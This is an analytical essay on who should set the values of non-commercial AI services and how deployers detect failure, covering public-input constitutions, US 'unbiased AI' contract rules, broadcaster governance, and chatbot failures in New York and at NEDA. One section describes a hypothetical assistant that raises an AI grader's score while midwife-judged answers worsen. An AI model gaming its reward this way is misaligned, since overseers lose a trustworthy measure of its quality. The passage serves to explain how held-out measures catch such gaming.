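| A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.20 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

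Statement B wins although more people support A. This prevents a majority from simply imposing its views, and it resembles the product rule for combining two groups' benefits. It also removes the statements on which the groups disagree most, so the final document is likely to leave out the controversies for which a developer most needs guidance.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and age. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. Public input therefore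 made a measurable but modest difference in the experiment, and a smaller one to Anthropic's commercial product. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

*Collective alignment*, an OpenAI exercise from August 2025, came closer to testing real cases. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. The exercise was better than the Swiss survey at finding disagreement because participants had to prefer one answer to another. But OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, and it reported changes to the document, not how much any model's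 answers changed.

In all three exercises, the developer chose the questions and could ignore the replies, so these were consultations. A citizens' panel would have some authority if the deployer promised in advance to adopt its decision or publish reasons for refusing.

### American rules for "unbiased" AI

The United States offers a test of the government's claim, because in 2025 it began writing values into its contracts for language models. President Trump's order of 23 July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user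 asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget director turned this into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies then wrote clauses for their own contracts. The Department of Energy's clause appears in a document with the same title (Department of Energy, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote another, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes its terms.

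| Rule | What it requires of the model | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order, July 2025 | Truthful answers, and no slant towards dogmas "such as DEI" | Agency heads |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same principles, without naming DEI | Agencies, from the supplier's documents |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | The supplier runs the tests, and the department decides whether it has broken the contract |
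| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | GSA can run its own tests and suspend the model at any time |

Much of this is ordinary good practice. A supplier must provide at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, an agency can ask for the system prompt and the results of "prompt-pair" tests, which compare the model's answers to matching questions about, say, a Republican and a Democrat. Suppliers can satisfy the order's rule on ideological judgements by disclosing such judgements, so the rule works more like a transparency requirement than a ban. A charity that rents a model could reasonably ask for the same documents.

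Supporters of the "woke AI" executive order argue that a model will reflect somebody's values anyway. A City Journal article by someone who helped officials define "woke AI" points out that companies already choose values when they write documents such as Anthropic's constitution, and that the order leaves them free to sell whatever they like to other customers. This is the best argument for the order. Few people would object if an agency told its own press officers to stay out of party politics. The order also cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of Vikings and popes. In *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated".

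One objection is that nobody can be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every answer on a political topic takes some position, and that declining to answer can favour one side too. Even checking for neutrality requires a neutral standard. But the paper also holds that developers can approximate neutrality, and a rule can usefully require an approximation. The Energy Department's clause requires more than an approximation. Read literally, it would forbid a model from disadvantaging any viewpoint, including the view that the moon landings were faked, while another part of the clause requires factual answers.

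A more serious problem is that the order requires neutrality but names one side's ideas as its example of bias. It lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that count as DEI. Suppose an agency's staff ask a model why Black families in America have less wealth on average than white families. A full answer would have to discuss past discrimination in housing and lending, but a cautious supplier might leave it out. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The budget office dropped the phrase and GSA dropped most of the language about ideology. Three weeks later, the Pentagon issued contract templates to carry out the original order and told its buyers compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

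The government also judges truthfulness, sometimes on subjects where it has taken a side. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that agency leaders could use this vague standard to impose their own views on matters like climate change. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. A CDC chatbot that reported those studies' findings would then have contradicted its own agency.

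City Journal and the Brennan Center both expect federal contracts to influence the whole industry. City Journal welcomes this, while the Brennan Center fears that a student using ChatGPT will get answers shaped to please officials. R Street, a think tank that otherwise supports the administration's plan for AI, also worries about government overreach. If the rules change the models that everyone uses, the analogy with instructing one's own press officers no longer holds. However, both sides were making predictions, and neither offers evidence that a commercial model's answers have changed.

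Critics also complain that the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that suppliers evaluate themselves and receive the complaints about their own products. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Her example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which remained in wide federal use after a coalition of campaign groups, including her own, documented conspiratorial answers and Holocaust denial talking points. If officials enforce a neutrality rule against some suppliers and overlook others, the rule becomes partisan. GSA may run its own tests, which answers part of her complaint, but the clause lets the government add any factors it chooses to the test. The order also gives citizens no right to sue if an agency ignores it.

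GSA also opened its clause to public comment, and here the comments changed the text. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 75 arrived over the summer. Palantir, which supplies other companies' models through its own software, called it irrational to hold it responsible for models it doesn't control. A trade coalition added that such contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. By October, GSA had changed the requirement to "reasonable efforts". Suppliers thus had more visible influence on these rules in a few months than 1,000 members of the public had on Claude. The suppliers had lawyers to write their comments and contracts to lose, whereas people who might later ask a federal chatbot about their pensions had little reason to know about the consultation.

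### Paying for a service without controlling it

Public broadcasters faced the same problem long before AI. Only the state could make everyone pay, but a minister who controlled the news could use it to stay in office. Many democracies responded with arm's-length governance, in which the state funds the broadcaster and sets its general duties while others decide what to broadcast.

The BBC has four layers of protection. A royal charter, which lasts about a decade, sets its mission and guarantees its independence. A board runs it, and Ofcom, a separate regulator, enforces standards. Households fund it through a licence fee, so it doesn't rely on a yearly vote of money. Each layer has a gap. The government negotiates each new charter, chooses the board's chair, and sets the level of the fee, which it can threaten to freeze. In 2023 the chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found he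 had not disclosed contacts with Boris Johnson, the prime minister who selected him, including one about a man offering Johnson financial help.

German courts have defended the separation more firmly. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies, where they had held about 44 per cent. An independent commission works out how much money the broadcasters need, and the state parliaments are supposed to depart from its figure only for narrow reasons. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase in 2020, the arrangement held only because the court was willing to overrule elected politicians and imposed the increase the following year.

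In the United States, legal safeguards failed to protect public broadcasting's funding from political pressure. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to stations, barred officials from controlling programmes, and later began approving the money two years ahead to limit political pressure. These measures did not oblige a future Congress to keep paying. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion already approved for the next two years, after the president accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias. He signed the cancellation the day after his order on woke AI. The corporation began closing within days, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. NPR and PBS survived on other income, but the cuts hit small rural stations hardest, as they had depended most on the grants.

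The vote can be defended, because elected representatives are entitled to stop paying for something, and a broadcaster that no voter can influence might ignore half the country. But a government can respond to bias by openly changing the broadcaster's duties or strengthening the regulator. Cutting all the funding also punishes stations whose programmes nobody had complained about, and warns every other recipient of public funds that they could lose theirs too.

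A public AI service could copy the better parts of these arrangements. The government would set the mission and several years' funding in advance, a board that no minister could dismiss would approve the principles, and an outside body would test the answers. Apertus has only some of these features. The Swiss Confederation funds it, as USI's *Apertus* (2025) explains. Researchers wrote its charter without politicians dictating it, which is good, but no independent board approved it on the public's behalf. The director of a partner institute told the university that the team checks answers against "the principles of Swiss democracy".

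### Foundations

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations escape both of the usual checks on power, since they have no customers who can leave and no voters who can remove them. He also defends foundations on the grounds that this freedom lets them pay for slow and risky experiments that companies and politicians avoid. A trial that may show a popular chatbot to be useless is one example.

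Their influence begins with the choice of problem, before anyone writes a reward or a charter. Aspen Digital, part of an American non-profit, compared public priorities with existing AI projects. In a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, ending hunger ranked first among the United Nations' development goals. Only 3.6 per cent of 13,592 projects in a database of AI for those goals addressed hunger, compared with 36 per cent for industry and infrastructure and about 25 per cent for health. Aspen Digital blames research incentives, because grants and publications tend to go to work that scores well on popular tests, few of which concern hunger.

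The mismatch is striking, but counting projects doesn't show how much money each received. People who rank hunger first may also prefer food or cash to an AI system. Aspen Digital did find published evidence that AI could help with hunger, and it plans to have food security specialists define new tests for developers. It is sensible for the public to choose the problem and for experts to specify what progress would look like. Still, hungry people take part mainly by answering a poll, and a foundation paid for the work.

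Funders can ask beneficiaries about trade-offs. In 2019 GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, had IDinsight survey nearly 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked them to choose between programmes that would save lives and ones that would give families cash. Respondents valued saving lives, especially young children's, more highly than GiveWell had assumed, and GiveWell changed its calculations. This is a much better test than the Swiss survey, because every answer meant giving something up. Yet GiveWell gave the survey a weight of 30 per cent and its donors' views 60 per cent, so beneficiaries influenced the decision without controlling it, and they had no way to appeal against the weighting.

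A charity that depends on one foundation can partly protect itself from the funder's influence by agreeing on the mission at the start, publishing any later request to change the system's answers, and giving beneficiaries seats on the board that approves those requests. A funder should be free to demand honest measurement and to stop paying if the service fails, but it has a much weaker claim to decide what a midwife's AI assistant tells a woman about contraception.

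### Matching the question to the decider

No claimant has a good claim to every question, so a deployer can divide the questions up. For the health line, a reasonable division would be:

| Question | Who decides | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state pay for the line, and whom should it serve? | Elected government | Voters |
| Which symptoms mean that a woman must go to hospital now? | Midwives and doctors | An outside clinical reviewer |
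| Should this woman give birth at home? | The woman | Nobody, though the line must tell her the risks |
| Should calls go to the women at most risk or to those who will respond best? | A panel of beneficiaries and citizens, shown the numbers | The board, which must publish its reasons |
| How should the line answer questions about the government's own health policy? | An independent board | A regulator or a court |
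| Does the service deserve another grant? | The funder, using results it did not produce itself | Other funders |

Surveys have handled the panel's question worse than any other. Asking whether the line should be fair and effective would produce another 97 per cent agreement. A useful panel would have to choose between a policy that adds 500 weeks of listening among high-risk women and one that adds 900 weeks, mostly among women who already have help.

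People will also disagree about which row a question belongs in. A doctor could take the decision about home birth away from the mother by calling it a matter of safety, and a minister could call an awkward fact about vaccines political. The deployer should therefore publish the division of questions before the first such dispute. It should also not let a claimant who would gain from reclassifying a question decide where it belongs.

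## What tells a non-commercial deployer that its system is failing?

Even if midwives, citizens and an independent board agree on how a health line should answer, the line can give answers that none of them would accept. A company with a bad product loses customers. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Leaving takes a customer little effort and shows up in the accounts, but it doesn't reveal what went wrong. People who complain can explain the problem, but they need time, confidence and somebody to complain to.

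The operator of a free service can miss both of the signals Hirschman described, users leaving and users complaining. His example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even as customers moved their freight to lorries. Public money covered the losses, so managers could ignore them, and the customers who left were the ones most likely to have complained. The same could happen to a public advice line for farmers if its most demanding callers move to a commercial chatbot. Callers with no alternative can't leave, and they may not complain for fear of annoying the only people who help them.

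A caller also has to realise that an answer was wrong. Suppose a line serves two groups of 1,000 people. In the first, half of those who get a wrong answer notice, and a fifth of those who notice complain. In the second, which has had less schooling, a tenth notice and a twentieth of those complain.

| Group | Wrong answers | People who notice | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 40 | 20 | 4 |
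| Less schooling | 120 | 12 | 0.6 |

The second group gets three times as many wrong answers and makes about a seventh as many complaints. A manager who relied on complaints would try to improve the service for the first group.

### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for small business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. THE CITY (2024), a local non-profit newsroom, reported that the chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and that the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In its launch statement, the City of New York (2023) described the chatbot as in beta and said it would gain functions in the coming months.

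The Markup, a technology newsroom, tested the chatbot and published the results with THE CITY on 29 March 2024. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal, with rare exceptions for the vouchers. Hardly any of the people these answers could hurt would have complained about the chatbot. A waiter who lost tips would not have used it himself, and his employer would have had no reason to doubt an official website.

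It is unclear what the city was monitoring. At a panel that March, the commissioner for small business services said the chatbot had "garnered trust" and could serve people at any hour without putting them on hold. THE CITY's account of the panel mentions no measure of accuracy. The chatbot's page already warned of occasional incorrect answers, so officials knew of the general risk.

Within days, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot and kept it online. The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes in its early days and then improved. The comparison has some merit, since human advisers make mistakes too, but it sets no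 limit on how many errors are acceptable or for how long.

The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. It had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, but conceded that closing it would do little to reduce a $12 billion budget gap.

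The chatbot probably did not need a better training target, because a good answer only had to match the city's own rules. A small test before launch would have found the problem. If one answer in ten were wrong, a lawyer who asked 50 ordinary questions would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing no errors. She would need to ask each question several times, because the chatbot's answers varied. But poor monitoring does not explain the 22 months. By April 2024 the city knew about the errors, and it had announced no standard that the chatbot had to meet to stay online.

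### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had much better evidence for its chatbot, Tessa. Researchers designed Tessa to deliver a prevention course to young women at risk of an eating disorder, using replies written by experts. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* reports a 2021 randomised trial with 700 women. Compared with women on a waiting list, those who used Tessa became less concerned about their weight and shape, by about 0.2 standard deviations after six months. They were also more likely to stay free of a clinical eating disorder, though the course didn't change how much they idealised thinness.

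The researchers also read what Tessa said to people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes monthly reviews covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. In one exchange, Tessa asked a user when she had felt best about her body. The user answered that it was when she was underweight, and Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. The team replaced such automatic praise with more neutral replies.

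Unlike the earlier version, the version of Tessa that failed used generative AI to compose new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa for free, added this feature in a 2022 upgrade. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive says nobody told the charity and that it would have refused.

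In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass quickly removed the wording. It said the wording came from the prewritten replies, but the original researchers deny writing it. Cass says it corrected another answer early in 2023. Then in late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, about seven months after the first warning.

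NEDA had also announced that it was closing its human helpline. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa was due to replace the staff on 1 June, though NEDA later said the two decisions were separate. The trial could not have justified replacing helpline staff with Tessa, because it tested a prevention course on women at risk, and people who contact a helpline may already be ill.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an algorithm judged the tone of each comment and helped select the reply. That algorithm could choose the wrong reply, but it could not compose a calorie limit. The upgraded Tessa could, and continued expert review would probably have caught the problem. The reviewers would have needed to be specialists, because the advice would have looked harmless to most people. NEDA would probably also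 have caught it by asking Tessa a fixed set of questions after every change, since Maxwell's first question was among the most obvious to ask.

The failures of both chatbots are known because outsiders with unusual knowledge happened to look, so these two cases can't show how often such failures go unnoticed.

### A programme that looked for its own failure

The charity Evidence Action looked for failure in a programme that appeared to work. The programme, No Lean Season, lent poor families in northern Bangladesh about $12, enough for one person to travel and find work elsewhere during the hungry months before harvest. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that in the first trial in 2008, the offer raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36 to 58 per cent, and people in those households ate at least 550 more calories a day. A 2014 trial also found large effects. GiveWell named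 the programme a top charity in 2017.

That year the programme offered loans to about 158,000 households, roughly ten times as many as the year before. *NLS 2017 Summary of Results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) describes a new randomised trial that tested whether the earlier benefits persisted at the larger scale. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of that trial and a further one in 2018 with the programme's own records.

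| Year | Borrowers who migrated, from the records | Increase in migration due to the offer, from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | just under two thirds | 22 percentage points |
| 2017 | over 90% | 4 points |
| 2018 | 70% | 12 points |

The programme's records looked best in the year it achieved least. The trial results come from the districts where the programme began. The 2017 increase could easily be due to chance, and in 2018 the offer had no effect in the new districts.

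Mitchell and colleagues blame managers' practice of judging loan officers by the number of loans they made. A family that already planned to send a migrant was a safe prospect, and its loan counted as a success even though it didn't change the family's decision. Similarly, the American job centres got credit for people who would have found work anyway. In 2018 only just over half of the eligible households remembered being offered a loan, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember an offer. This is indirect evidence that loan officers favoured such families, since people forget offers, and it doesn't explain the failure in the new districts. Severe floods may also have reduced the effect in 2017.

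GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* reports that the 2017 results halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018 and announced its closure in June 2019. The trial was only one of the reasons for the closure. According to Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity had also ended its relationship with its local partner after allegations of bribery, which an investigation could not corroborate. Finding and training a new partner might have taken two years.

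Evidence Action made the decision before it had the 2018 results. An increase of 12 points is well below what the pilots achieved, but a smaller programme with different incentives for loan officers might have been worth keeping. The charity said it had not concluded that such subsidies don't work.

### Tests before launch

Broadcasters in Britain and Germany must justify some new services before launching them. The BBC's public value test, as Riemann describes it, assessed how well a proposal served public purposes such as education and citizenship, and how it would affect the market. Germany's three-step test covers society's democratic, social and cultural needs, the effect on media markets and public opinion, and the cost.

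These tests can stop a project. In 2009 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, rejected a £68 million plan for local video because it expected too little public benefit and too much harm to local newspapers. The service was never launched, so nobody can observe whether it would have been worth having.

A public value test would probably have approved MyCity's chatbot, because business owners did need clear information about the rules. Riemann also points out that the tests cover new services, while existing ones are assessed daily by other measures, often usage. ZDF built its Compass partly to fill that gap. An AI deployer could narrow the gap by requiring a new test whenever a supplier changes how the system produces answers, which would have covered Tessa's upgrade.

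### Measures kept out of training

A held-out measure is one that the deployer doesn't use to train the system or reward staff. Suppose a health line trains its assistant to raise a score from an AI grader. Midwives who can't see that score also judge 200 randomly chosen conversations from each version.

| Version | AI grader's score | Conversations the midwives approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
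| 2 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 85% | 65% |
| 5 | 91% | 55% |

Both measures rise up to version 3, so training is probably improving the answers. After that, the assistant earns more points from the grader while its answers get worse. A team that saw only the first column would release version 5, which the midwives like no better than version 1.

The team could not be sure of this at version 4, because the drop was five points and, with 200 conversations per version, a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations per version, a five-point drop would be fairly clear. The team could pause training at version 4 and have the midwives read more conversations before deciding.

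No Lean Season is evidence for this method. Its target was loans, and its held-out measure was a comparison with villages that received no offers. The comparison worked because loan officers could not improve the result by choosing easier clients. The midwives' approval is less independent, since they read the same conversations as the AI grader and can't see whether a caller reached the hospital.

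### Reading a sample of conversations

Expert review can take little time. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time to make changes. In the last 26,305 user comments, they found only a few minor errors. The same team wrote the replies, revised them and judged the result without a fixed rubric, so an outside reviewer might have found more errors.

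Reviewing a random sample of conversations reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. If reviewers read 300 random conversations and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. On a line with 20,000 calls a day, there could still be nearly 200 dangerous answers daily. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000. It is more efficient to read a small random sample together with a larger share of the conversations about bleeding, medicines or suicide.

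### Complaints with consequences

In response to NEDA's first warning, Cass removed some wording but evidently did not review the system thoroughly enough to prevent the next failure. A complaints officer who can only forward messages to the supplier will tend to get narrow fixes like this. An officer with the power to suspend the system could have kept Tessa offline until specialists had tested it.

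Outside bodies can have such powers too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. New York's commissioner mentioned the case at the March panel and said, "That can't happen to government." The city's disclaimer instead left businesses to bear the cost of relying on its chatbot. Compulsory remedies make a deployer bear a cost it would otherwise escape, though one tribunal ruling is little evidence that they improve systems.

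Even a powerful complaints office won't hear from people who don't know they were misinformed. So the deployer has to contact some users at random, including people who stopped calling, and check what they were told. Comparing error rates with complaint rates for each group would show which groups are often misinformed but rarely complain.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

WJCT (2019) reported that Evidence Action had publicly promised to keep testing its programmes and close those without impact. The promise set no numerical threshold, so the charity still had to decide how much evidence was enough. But it had other programmes to spend money on and a funder that welcomed bad news, since GiveWell said the charity's openness had increased its confidence in Evidence Action. A charity with one product and one grant would find it much harder to close its programme.

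A precise stopping condition would name the measure, the limit and the person who must act. A health line might suspend its assistant the same day if two midwives agree that it gave a dangerous answer, and restart it only after it passes a fixed set of tests. The board could also agree in advance to end the service if a trial rules out a benefit large enough to justify the cost.

The board should close a service if the trial's confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit, not simply because the trial found no significant benefit. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a worthwhile effect will miss it one time in five, so closing every service without a significant result would close a fifth of those that have exactly that effect. Suppose the smallest worthwhile benefit is three more women in every 100 attending a clinic. If the confidence interval runs from one fewer to two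 more, the board should close the service. An interval from four fewer to six more means the trial was too small to decide, and the board needs either better evidence or a limit on how long it will wait for it.

The plan also has to cover the people who use the service. After NEDA disabled Tessa, the head of the charity that had sent the first warning asked what would happen to the tens of thousands of people who had used the helpline each year. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but it had already decided to close the helpline. Keeping it open until Tessa had passed its tests would have cost money, but those people would still have had someone to talk to.
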